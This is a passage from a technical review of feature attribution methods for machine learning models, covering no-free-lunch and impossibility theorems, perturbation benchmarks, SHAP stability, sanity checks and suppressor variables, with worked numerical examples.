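The bound also applies to the largest loss in Z₂, whereas local function approximation minimises the average. With squared error, d(f, G) for the parabola is ¼. The proof's neighbourhood for the tangent runs from 0 to 1 (or from 0 to −1), and the average squared error there is the average of t⁴, which is 0.2 and therefore below the bound. Concentrating Z₂ near t* can raise the average, but then Z₂ is hardly a neighbourhood of x.

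The theorem also does not guarantee that some other explanation does better in Z₂. The running example, x₂ + 6·x₁²·x₂ at (1, 2), does have such a trade-off. The table gives the average gradient-matching loss of two attributions under normal noise.

| Attribution | Loss at σ = 0.1 | Loss at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (24, 7), the gradient | 8.7 | 7,488 |
| (24, 31), SmoothGrad at σ = 2 | 582 | 6,912 |

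Each attribution fits best in the neighbourhood it comes from. The reason is simpler than Theorem 3. If two neighbourhoods have different best fits, no attribution can be the best fit in both. At σ = 2, however, the better fit's loss is only about 8% lower.

The classical no-free-lunch theorems have a different form. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) presents a version for prediction that treats all functions on a finite set of inputs as equally likely. For example, there are 16 ways to assign a 0 or 1 to four inputs. After a learner has seen the values of three inputs, two of the 16 functions remain possible, one with a 0 for the fourth input and one with a 1. Any prediction for the fourth input is right for one function and wrong for the other, so no learner beats chance on average. *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven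 Optimization* (2026) explains that Wolpert and Macready's corresponding theorem for optimisation implies that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all objectives.

Theorem 3 keeps one model fixed and does not average, so it does not imply that all attribution methods are equally good. For the parabola, the line g = 0 is closer to f than the line g = −5 at every point, and therefore in every neighbourhood.

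In practice, both kinds of theorem mean that one method can be called better than another only under some restriction. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) notes that one optimisation algorithm can beat another once the class of problems is narrow enough to have structure. For explanations, the corresponding restriction is to say which altered inputs matter. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies a neighbourhood, but the theorem doesn't show how to choose one.

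If f belongs to G, then d(f, G) = 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing, because every loss is at least zero. This case is the basis of Han and colleagues' rule for choosing a method.

### Model recovery

Their rule, model recovery, is that the explanation should reproduce the model f exactly if f belongs to the simple class. More precisely, for a given type of noise, such as normal or uniform, there must be some distribution of that type for which the best fit g* equals f. They describe this as a sanity check.

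For the linear model of an investor's capital, 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, three of the eight methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME) pass because they measure sensitivity and return the model's weights. The other five return contributions, ($105,000, $10,000), and fail.

This leads to different advice for different types of input.

| Input features | Recommended methods |
|---|---|
| Continuous | Gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, or integrated gradients without the multiplication by the input |
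| Binary | LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion |
| Discrete, with more than two values | None of the eight; design a new method with discrete noise |

The advice for binary inputs holds only if every feature equals 1. A mask can turn a 1 into a 0 but leaves a 0 unchanged. For the model 2x₁ + 3x₂ at (1, 0), LIME without a penalty therefore returns (2, 0) instead of (2, 3). Noise that flips features in both directions would avoid this problem.

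The advice for continuous inputs does not account for the type of model. The gradient and SmoothGrad, for example, return only zeros for a random forest. The advice also does not cover tables that mix continuous, binary and categorical features, which are common in practice.

### The sine example

Han and colleagues argue that masking is unreliable for continuous inputs even when the simple models are not linear. Let f and all the models in G have the form sin(wt), and suppose we explain f at t = 1. Masking either keeps the feature at 1 or sets it to 0, so the fit uses only the outputs sin(w) and sin(0) = 0. Both outputs are zero when w is 0, π or 2π, so the fit cannot distinguish these three models.

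Recovery fails when w is an exact multiple of π, because the outputs are then zero. They state that this happens whenever w is at least nπ for an integer n, which is too broad. Recovery also fails at other values, because different values of w can give the same output. For example, the output is 0.84 at both w = 1 and w = π − 1 (about 2.14). Two outputs identify w only if we already know that it lies between −π/2 and π/2.

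The same problem affects discrete features. Suppose a feature takes whole-number values and the model is sin(πt/2), which gives 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 for t from 0 to 4. Masking the feature at t = 4 compares two outputs of zero and misses the changes in between. The table therefore lists new methods as the recommendation for discrete inputs.

An attribution of zero is correct in these cases, however, if it is meant to measure the feature's contribution, because replacing the feature with 0 does not change the output. The example is a reason not to use masking only if one wants to know how the model behaves between 0 and the feature's actual value.

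### Whether recovery is a fair test

Han and colleagues concede that integrated gradients and LIME fail the test because of how their losses are parameterised, not because they multiply the input by noise. If the simple model received the altered input instead of the noise, both methods would recover the weights of a linear model.

The change divides each attribution by the value of its feature. In the running example, integrated gradients then gives (8, 3) instead of (8, 6), and KernelSHAP gives (6, 4) instead of (6, 8). This reverses KernelSHAP's ranking of the two features, although the fitted outputs stay the same. Anyone who knows the input can convert between the two versions as long as no feature is zero. A zero feature contributes zero whatever its weight, so masks cannot recover that weight even after the change.

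Model recovery therefore tests mainly whether a method reports a sensitivity or a contribution. It assumes the right answer for a linear model is the list of weights. Completeness requires the weights times the distances from the baseline, and the modified methods no longer satisfy it. For example, the modified KernelSHAP attribution of the investor's capital is (1.05, 10), which does not add up to $115,000. Someone who wants to know where the $115,000 came from has no reason to require model recovery.

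The rule also does little to help users choose among the methods that pass it. Every noise width recovers a linear model, so the rule accepts both (24, 7) and (24, 31) in the running example. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the last step is to decide which neighbourhood suits the application. Users must still make most of the choice themselves for non-linear models, which are the ones people most want to explain.

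Their framework can at least be used to design a method once the user has specified what it should do. They propose SparseSmoothGrad, which adds a penalty for each non-zero weight to SmoothGrad's loss so that the explanation includes only a few features. For a linear g, this has a closed-form solution, although they say it has none. The solution is the SmoothGrad attribution with every entry whose square is smaller than the penalty set to zero. With a penalty of 100, the attribution (24, 7.06) becomes (24, 0).

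### The recovery and perturbation experiments

Han and colleagues tested recovery with a linear regression trained on the WHO life-expectancy data and a logistic regression trained on the home equity credit data (HELOC), explaining 100 test points from each dataset. SmoothGrad and the gradient matched the weights, while the other five methods matched the weights times the inputs. For linear regression, both results already follow from the algebra.

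A further experiment tested which methods best identify important features. For each of 100 test points, the team altered the k features that a method ranked highest or lowest, either by setting them to zero (the binary version) or by adding normal noise many times and averaging the results (the continuous version). If a method is good, altering its top features should change the prediction a lot, and altering its bottom features should barely change it.

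LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when the test replaced features with zeros, while SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when it added noise. This pattern held across both datasets, the models, and tests of top and bottom features.

Han and colleagues present this as an illustration of Theorem 3, but the models included a linear regression, for which d(f, G) = 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The difference between sensitivity and contribution is enough to produce the pattern. Setting feature i of a linear model to zero changes the output by |wᵢxᵢ|, whereas adding noise of the same size to each feature changes it in proportion to |wᵢ|. In the investment model, setting a feature to zero changes the prediction by that feature's contribution, which is larger for x₁. Adding noise with a standard deviation of $1,000 changes the prediction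 by an average of about $840 when added to x₁ and $7,980 when added to x₂. A method therefore scores better on the first test if it ranks x₁ first, and on the second if it ranks x₂ first.

They also draw a broader lesson, which the experiment does support: the perturbation in a test determines how well each method performs on it.

### Benchmarks that favour their own perturbation

Infidelity is the average squared error when an attribution is used to predict the effects of perturbations. Sarpong and Commey give a formula for the attribution with the best possible infidelity score under any chosen distribution of perturbations. The formula is a least-squares fit, so the choice of distribution determines which attribution scores best.

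The table shows how four attributions of the running example score on three versions of the test, where lower is better. The first version removes one feature at random, the second removes both, and the third adds normal noise with σ = 0.1. For the noise version, we first divide each attribution by the feature values to convert it to output per unit of input.

| Method | Remove one | Remove both | Add noise |
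|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, (24, 14) | 72 | 576 | 0.06 |
| Occlusion-1, (12, 14) | 0 | 144 | 1.50 |
| Integrated gradients, (8, 6) | 40 | 0 | 2.78 |
| Baseline Shapley value, (6, 8) | 36 | 0 | 3.39 |

Occlusion-1 scores best on the first test because it computes exactly what that test measures. The two complete methods tie on the second test, which checks only the total. Gradient times input scores best on the third test and worst on the other two. The scores have no sampling error, and the model is the same in all three tests.

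*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for Deletion, the test that removes pixels in order of importance. The paper's version adds up the class score after each step, so a lower total is better. If removed pixels are set to zero and the model is linear, the best order runs from the largest wᵢxᵢ to the smallest. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, Occlusion and RISE all produce this order. RISE's values differ from the others, but this doesn't affect its score because Deletion uses only the ranking.

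When the test instead adds uniform noise between 0 and 1, the best order depends only on the weights. Picard and colleagues conclude that the gradient and SmoothGrad are then optimal, but their proof has a sign error. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the lowest total comes from starting with the smallest weights. Their result holds if the test subtracts the noise. Either way, the best order with noise can differ from the best order with zeros, even for a linear model.

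They also tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with the image classifier ResNet50. The methods' ranking under Deletion depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. Insertion, which starts from a fully replaced image and restores the most important pixels first, gave a more stable ranking. But about 80% of the Insertion score came from images unlike any the network had trained on, so the stable ranking may mostly reflect how the network handles unnatural images.

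No standard replacement solved the problem, because those that removed more information also produced less natural images. Filling the gap with realistic content can fail too. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, an image generator may replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues propose a replacement image optimised so that the activations feeding the network's last layer are zero. It offered a better compromise than the existing replacements, but a benchmark that uses it still depends on a choice of replacement.

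Other kinds of benchmark have related problems. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) describes a metric introduced in the same paper as GreedyAS, an attribution method that optimises that metric. GreedyAS should score best on it, so its score is weak evidence of its quality in other respects. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that one existing test could not distinguish real attribution methods from a random choice of pixels.

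Retraining is one way to avoid unnatural inputs. The ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) test masks the features that a method ranks highest, trains a new model on the masked data, and checks whether accuracy falls more than after random masking. Sarpong and Commey consider it one of the more defensible tests, though it takes a lot of compute. But it can't show which features the original model relied on, and neither could the retraining in the breast cancer experiment.

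Evaluations of attributions can also disagree on synthetic data with a known answer. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) used eight synthetic datasets in which the researchers knew which part of each series distinguished the two classes. When attributions were compared with those known parts, the ones for class 1 scored better in seven datasets, but in perturbation tests the ones for class 0 scored better in six. The known parts describe the data, and a trained model may rely on only a fraction of them, such as the moment when the level of a series changes. The disagreement therefore does not show which evaluation is wrong about the model.

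### Guarantees for models that are not simple

Zhang and colleagues (2025), two of whom worked on the original framework, still cite it as a source of principled practical recommendations. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) are more critical. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, they regard proofs that a method recovers a linear or additive model as reassuring sanity checks that do not cover the complex models people need to explain.

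"Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions" examines what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the prediction. Many functions are consistent with that prediction, and fewer are consistent with both the prediction and the explanation. The paper defines an explanation as informative if the smaller set is also less complex, meaning that its functions are less able to fit random labels. By this definition, the gradient is not informative about differentiable functions in general, and SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general.

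Suppose we know only that a differentiable function has value 0 and slope 0 at t = 0. Its value at t = 0.01 could still be anything, because nothing limits how sharply the function bends in between. If we also know that its second derivative never exceeds 2 in absolute value, then the function stays within t² of its tangent at t = 0, so at t = 0.1 the tangent is wrong by at most 0.01.

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative when the model's gradients and curvature are small enough, and that SHAP does for shallow trees. The developer can also guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. These conditions are more useful than Theorem 3 for deciding when to trust an explanation, because they limit the error near the input, while the theorem only guarantees a large error somewhere.

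An outsider usually does not know the curvature of a neural network or the depth of a company's decision trees, so the developer would have to disclose them. The definition of "informative" is demanding, because it concerns what one can infer about the model as a whole. A gradient that does not meet this definition still correctly gives the model's sensitivity at the input, which may be all a developer wants to know when checking a single prediction.

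## What complete and linear attributions cannot reveal about a model

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that using methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients to infer how a small change in a feature would affect a model's output can be no better than random guessing. For example, a rejected loan applicant who learns that salary had a large positive attribution cannot reliably conclude that a slightly higher salary would have raised the score.

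### Attribution as a hypothesis test

The applicant is choosing between two hypotheses about the model: the score rises when salary increases slightly, or it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the attribution as the evidence and allow any rule for turning it into a verdict. Two numbers measure how good a rule is:

- Sensitivity is the probability that the verdict is "rises" when the score does rise.
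- Specificity is the probability that the verdict is "falls" when the score does fall.

Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "rises" with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher total, provided that two conditions hold:

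- The class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near x does not limit its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
- The baseline, or at least part of its distribution, lies outside the neighbourhood that the hypotheses concern.

The argument needs slightly more than linearity, the property that the attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of the models' attributions. It also requires that each feature in an additive model get exactly the change in its own term, as it does with integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value. Otherwise, a method could add ∂f/∂x₁ to one feature's score and subtract it from another's. It would still be complete and linear in the usual sense, but its scores could reveal the slope.

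### Two models with the same attribution

A single feature t is enough to show why the theorem holds. Let the input be t = 1 and the baseline 0.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | t | 3t − 4·ReLU(t − ½) |
| Output at the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Output at t = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of t | 1 | 1 |
| Output at t = 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Gradient at t = 1 | 1 | −1 |

A small increase in t raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. A rule that uses only the attribution must treat both models alike. If it outputs "rises" with probability p, it is correct for A with probability p and for B with probability 1 − p.

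The same construction works for any local behaviour. One can choose the model's shape near x, then change the model elsewhere until its output at the baseline gives any desired attribution. Adding the same functions of other features to both models makes their full lists of attributions match too.

Integrated gradients, the baseline Shapley value, Occlusion-1 and LIME all give t an attribution of 1 in both models, because the four methods give the same attributions on additive models. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that any of them can be used to answer the applicant's question.

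The gradient does answer it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can succeed at tasks of this kind where SHAP and integrated gradients fail. But the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. If a model's output is rising at t = 1 but turns sharply down at t = 1.01, the gradient at t = 1 gives the wrong answer about t = 1.1.

Moving the baseline to 0.9 can also help. The attribution is then 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, so its sign matches the local slope. The difficulty comes from using a comparison with a distant input to answer a question about inputs near x.

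Attributions can also reveal more if the reader knows that the model's output either never falls or never rises as salary increases. The sign of a non-zero salary attribution from baseline Shapley or integrated gradients then shows which of the two is true, provided the reader knows whether the applicant's salary is above or below the baseline. This doesn't apply to Model B, whose output rises and then falls.

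The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not imply that SHAP is usually wrong about trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues also describe a setting in which the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

### A common misreading

The theorem assumes that an attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients both are, and its conclusion is about what a user can infer from such a method. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. They are also wrong that this makes disagreement among methods unavoidable.

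The theorem applies to each method separately, so it does not concern disagreement between methods. In the example above, four methods fail while agreeing exactly. The theorem also differs from the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues, which concerns how badly an explanation fits the model in some neighbourhood.

### Completeness against local dependence

In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove that two properties conflict for piecewise linear models, such as ReLU networks. They call an attribution weakly dependent on the input if it stays constant within each linear region, as the gradient does.

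Constant attributions cannot satisfy completeness in its usual sense, because their sum is constant while the output varies. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore use a looser definition, which counts a method as complete if one can recover the change in output from the input, the baseline, and the attributions at each. The gradient is complete in this sense for a linear model, since multiplying the weights by x − x′ gives the change.

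The gradients at the input and baseline are not enough to recover a model's output once its linear regions have different constants. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) both have gradient (1, 1) at the input (2, 1) and (0, 0) at the zero baseline. Their outputs at the input are 2 and 1, so no formula can recover both from the same gradients.

The general proof relies on counting parameters. A linear formula in D features has D + 1 parameters (D weights and a constant), so a list of D numbers cannot record them all. This argument requires the attribution to vary continuously with the parameters. Otherwise, one could interleave the digits of two numbers and store them as one. The proof also has exceptions, including networks without biases and cases where the input and baseline lie in the same region.

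Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the cost of completeness with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives:

| Input | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The model is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three inputs, but the ranking changes because the path from the baseline first crosses the region where x₂ has the larger weight. The example shows that integrated gradients lacks weak dependence. It does not demonstrate the impossibility, because neither formula has a constant and so the gradient satisfies both properties here.

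Their solution is to give the biases their own attributions, which are −1 and −2 for the two ReLU models. This satisfies both properties, but the explanation then has a number for every bias in the network as well as every feature.

### Recourse, spurious features and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their theorem to two practical tasks. In recourse, a person wants to know which change would improve their outcome. In spurious feature detection, a developer wants to know whether the model relies on something it should ignore, such as the background of a photograph. An attribution of zero does not show that the model ignores a feature. The model 2t − 4·ReLU(t − ½) outputs zero at both t = 0 and t = 1, so t gets an attribution of zero at t = 1, even though the slope there is −2.

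They tested the methods on both tasks with eight datasets. The results are curves of sensitivity against false-alarm rate, on which random guessing gives a diagonal line. SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than random guessing. The paper gives no summary figure, such as the area under each curve, so it is hard to say exactly how much better. The experiments still matter, because the theorem could hold even if the methods performed well on every model people actually train.

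Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model directly. One can find out whether a $1,000 salary increase would raise the score by entering the higher salary and comparing the two scores. For a range of possible changes, one can draw many at random and record how often the score rises. They estimate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough in one worked case. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives a similar number, 18,445, for estimating a proportion to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features.

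Direct queries have limits too. They require access to the model, and changing one feature while holding the rest fixed can create unrealistic inputs, just as removing features can. The number of possible changes also grows quickly if a person can alter several features together.

### Whether features with zero SHAP values are safe to drop

The theorem concerns the attribution at one input, and many attributions together can reveal more. Researchers often average absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that discarding a feature can be a mistake even if its SHAP value is zero on every real input. Their example, which they found by computer optimisation, is a function on a ring of data points.

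A simpler example is the model

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − 8·x₁·x₂

with four equally common inputs: (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). On all four, the output equals x₁. At (1, 0), marginal removal gives an output of 0 with nothing present, −1 with only x₁, 0 with only x₂, and 1 with both. Feature x₁ therefore adds −1 if it arrives first and +1 if it arrives second, so its SHAP value is zero. The same cancellation happens at (−1, 0), and x₁ also gets zero at the other two inputs. SHAP gives all the credit to x₂, although x₁ alone determines every real prediction.

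The cancellation depends on the model's outputs at (1, 1) and (−1, 1), inputs that never occur in the data. The SHAP values of x₁ there are −4 and 4. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero on the whole extended support, which includes every combination of values that the features take separately, then the model does not depend on that feature there.

In the proof, the SHAP value is Af − Bf, where A averages the value functions with feature i present and B averages those without it. Bf never depends on xᵢ, so if the SHAP value is zero everywhere, Af equals Bf and cannot depend on xᵢ either. The difficult step is to show that A loses no information about f, and therefore that f does not depend on xᵢ.

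In practice, one can shuffle each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values. In the example, this raises the average absolute SHAP value of x₁ from 0 to 0.5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend the guarantee to small averages and to KernelSHAP, even when KernelSHAP approximates the true values poorly. The result narrows the pessimistic reading of Bilodeau and colleagues by showing a task for which SHAP values can be used. But it does not help the loan applicant, because a feature that matters may push the score in either direction.

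*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also presents an impossibility result, which it argues is bleaker because it applies to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead, but this would not distinguish models A and B, which have only one feature. Günther and colleagues find that counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the prediction, are also uninformative about differentiable functions in general. They reach a similar conclusion about the gradient, which does not contradict Bilodeau and colleagues because it concerns the model as a whole rather than its behaviour at one point.

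### Auditing explanations from outside

Someone who receives an explanation may also want to check whether it is true. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* examines how many decisions and explanations an auditor who cannot query the model must collect to do this. For example, a company might give each job applicant a decision and a simple rule that supposedly matches the model for similar applicants. The auditor can test that rule only on other applicants in the group it covers.

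The number of cases needed therefore depends on the locality λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. The paper proves an upper bound that grows like 1/λ and a lower bound that grows almost as fast. The lower bound is a worst-case result, meaning that for any auditor, some model and explainer would defeat that auditor. Its proof also has a small constant, so the number of cases it shows to be necessary is well below 1/λ.

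The region that a linear explanation covers can be tiny even for simple problems. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model separates the middle sphere from the other two. Any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either misclassifies at least a sixth of the data in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, which is less than a billionth when there are 20 features.

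These bounds apply to gradient methods and LIME, which *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* treats as linear approximations within a region, but not to Shapley values, which have no obvious region. An auditor who could choose inputs would avoid the problem by querying the model inside the region, and the paper concludes that auditors need more access of this kind. It also warns that an explanation can pass the audit and still mislead. Günther and colleagues doubt that local explanations in their current form would satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, on the right to an explanation.

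### Choosing by the end task

A method can also be informative for one task and misleading for another. Suppose one sensor records x₁, the quantity of interest plus background noise, and a second records x₂, the noise alone. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the quantity exactly. All the contribution methods give x₂ importance because the model subtracts it. But x₂ on its own is unrelated to the quantity, so a scientist who reads the attribution as a list of measurements related to the quantity would be mistaken. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables and lists SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and the gradient among the methods that give them importance.

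The choice of method should therefore start from what the user wants to find out.

| Question | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| Would a slightly higher salary raise this score? | Enter the higher salary |
| Does the model use this feature at all? | Vary the feature while fixing the others, for many inputs |
| Is this feature related to the outcome in the world? | Study the data, because the model may use unrelated features |
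| How much did this feature contribute relative to a chosen baseline? | Use a contribution method and state how it divides interactions |

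## Whether disagreement is an error or an answer to a different question

If the right attribution method depends on the question, two methods that disagree may both be correct. A ruler and a scale give different numbers for the same parcel because one measures length and the other measures weight. Several researchers think of attribution methods this way, a view we can call pluralism.

### The pluralist argument

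The argument has three steps:

1. Each method correctly computes a defined quantity.
2. Different methods compute different quantities.
3. Different values for different quantities do not contradict each other, so the disagreement is not an error.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, and that changing the baseline changes the question. Han and colleagues accept that more than one explanation can be valid, but once someone has specified a neighbourhood, they regard the explanation that fits the model best there as the best one.

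Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. Under their Principle 1, we can learn about the model from a disagreement only to the extent that the two methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Changing the baseline from zero to the data average, for example, can reverse the sign of most features' integrated gradients attributions. Sarpong and Commey consider this correct behaviour unless the researcher hides the baseline or presents the result as the only valid one.

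### Scores that change from run to run

Two runs of LIME with too few masks can give different scores for the same quantity. Two runs of SHAP can also differ, because the background rows that replace absent features are a random sample.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* used 100 background rows per run. On the credit dataset GMSC, two runs on the same prediction of the same neural network had different top features in 42.9% of comparisons. Choosing the rows more carefully reduced this only to 32.0%. GMSC has ten features, so each run could evaluate every subset of them, and so the choice of background rows was probably the main source of variation.

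For example, take the linear model f = x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1.1), where the features are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With unlimited background data, the SHAP values are 1 and 1.1. With 100 background rows, each value has a standard error of 0.1, so x₁ gets the larger value in about 24% of runs, and two runs rank different features first 36% of the time. With 10,000 rows, the ranking almost never changes.

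The pluralist argument that differing results answer different questions works only for quantities that someone chose on purpose. A pluralist could say that each set of 100 rows is its own baseline, so every run correctly answers its own question. But nobody wanted to know how the applicant compares with those particular 100 people, and if any accidental setting could define a new question, no result could be wrong.

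A stable result can still be far from the intended quantity. Summarising the background data with K-means clustering, instead of sampling random rows, makes SHAP values much more stable. On GMSC with a decision tree, however, the top-three lists from the K-means version differed from those based on the full training data by more than the paper's threshold in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows. The clusters define a different background distribution, so more runs would only confirm the SHAP values for that distribution, which may not be the one the user intended.

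### Scores that barely depend on the model

Another kind of error occurs when an attribution depends too little on the model. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two sanity checks for this in 2018, which Sarpong and Commey summarise. One replaces the model's weights with random values, and the other trains the model on data with shuffled labels. Both changes should substantially alter the attribution.

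Guided backpropagation fails both checks, according to Sarpong and Commey's table of published results. The gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients pass both, while Grad-CAM and its variants have mixed results. A failure matters because heatmaps can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* notes that explanations of image classifiers often resemble the output of a simple edge detector, which uses only the image.

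Later work examined why some methods have this problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 analysis by Sixt and colleagues of convergence problems in LRP, Deep Taylor and DeepLIFT. Convergence can arise when a rule passes down only positive shares of relevance. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other. After five layers, the left unit has 50.2% of the relevance if it all started on the left, and 49.8% if it all started on the right. The attribution is therefore almost the same whichever output one explains, and randomising the top layer would hardly change it.

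Sarpong and Commey point out that the checks are necessary but not sufficient. In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + 6·x₁²·x₂ at (1, 2), the gradient is (24, 7). A faulty program that swapped the two entries and returned (7, 24) would pass them, because its output would still change with the model.

The result can also depend on how one measures change. If 80% of an image's pixels have the value zero, gradient times input gives those pixels a score of zero for every network. Heatmaps from two networks can therefore look alike even if their other scores are unrelated. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat a pass or fail as a fact about one implementation, architecture and dataset, rather than about a method's formula.

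A pluralist can accept all this by requiring that the quantity describe the model's behaviour, but that requirement is still weak. *Explainable AI needs formalization* argues that many methods are defined only by their algorithm, so "the method defines the problem it solves". LIME's inventors, for example, never said which features LIME ought to highlight. If the correct answer is whatever the algorithm returns, the method is trivially correct.

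### Suppressor variables

Two methods can correctly compute different quantities and both mislead the user if neither quantity is the one the user wants. The clearest evidence comes from suppressor variables, which are features that improve a model's predictions although they are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. A doctor who sees a large attribution for sex may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

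Wilming and colleagues work out a simple case exactly. The outcome y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature x₁ is y plus noise, while x₂ is only noise, but the noise in the two features is correlated. The best classifier uses x₂ to cancel some of the noise in x₁. Its weight on x₂, relative to its weight on x₁, is

w₂/w₁ = −c·s₁/s₂

where c is the correlation of the noise and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations. We can use the noise variances from the paper's plots, 0.8 and 0.5, and set c to 0.8. Then x₁ alone allows 87% accuracy and x₂ alone allows only 50%, which is chance, but together they allow 97%. The scores are as follows.

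| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Pixel flipping (rise in squared error when a weight is set to zero) | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error when a feature is shuffled) | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Activation pattern (covariance of the feature with the output) | 0.91 | 0 |

The paper's formula for the activation pattern omits the variance of y and would give 0.20 for x₁, but the zero for x₂ is correct.

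The gradient is slightly larger in absolute value for x₂ than for x₁, although x₂ carries no information about y on its own. Pixel flipping, which researchers often use to test whether attributions are faithful, also gives x₂ a positive score. Such a test would therefore support an attribution that highlights the suppressor x₂.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) built a larger version with synthetic images. Each image was a weighted sum of a pattern that depends on the class, a distracting pattern that does not, and random noise. They trained linear classifiers and checked whether each method highlighted only the pixels related to the class. Most of the methods they tested, which included LIME, SHAP and LRP, could not tell those pixels from suppressors. Most contribution methods agree on linear models like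 these, so methods can agree and still make this mistake.

Conditional removal does not solve the problem either, although its defenders recommend it for learning about the data. In the earlier two-sensor example, x₁ records a quantity plus background noise, x₂ records the noise, and the model x₁ − x₂ recovers the quantity. Here we assume that the quantity and the noise are independent and standard normal, and we explain the model's output of 1 at (1.5, 0.5).

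| Quantity | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Conditional removal, adding one feature to the empty input | 0.75 | 0 |

The two Shapley values for x₂ differ even in sign. Only the last row gives x₂ zero, because knowing the noise alone does not change the expected output. But this calculation can also give nonzero attributions to features the model never uses, as happened for f = x₁ with correlated features.

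*Explainable AI needs formalization* proposes the statistical association property, which requires a method to give a feature non-zero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. The paper considers this necessary for most of the purposes people have in mind, including checking models and making scientific discoveries. But it is the wrong requirement for some purposes, such as deciding which inputs to keep. Removing x₂ from the classifier above because it has no association with y would reduce the accuracy from 97% to 87%. For this decision, the methods that give x₂ importance are right and the activation pattern is misleading.

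In the paper's own examples, a regulator may want to know whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model, a physician whether a clinical model relies on features without biological relevance, and a developer which inputs the model doesn't need. The paper concludes that no single explanation can answer all three questions.

Even the question "what happens if x₂ changes?" has two meanings in the sensor example. If someone changes the model's input for x₂ from 0.5 to 0 and leaves x₁ alone, the output rises from 1 to 1.5. If the background noise itself falls to zero, the first sensor's reading also falls, to 1, and the output stays at 1.

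### Questions with one right answer

A method can be wrong once the question is fixed. In the synthetic images, the pixels related to the class are known, so if the question is which pixels those are, a method that highlights other pixels is wrong.

Another test compares attributions with something the model is known to use. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers, which inserts an artificial shortcut into the training data, such as a word that always appears with one label. The researchers first verify that the trained model uses the shortcut, then check whether each attribution method ranks the word near the top. A method that misses the word has failed at finding shortcuts, even if it computed some other quantity correctly.

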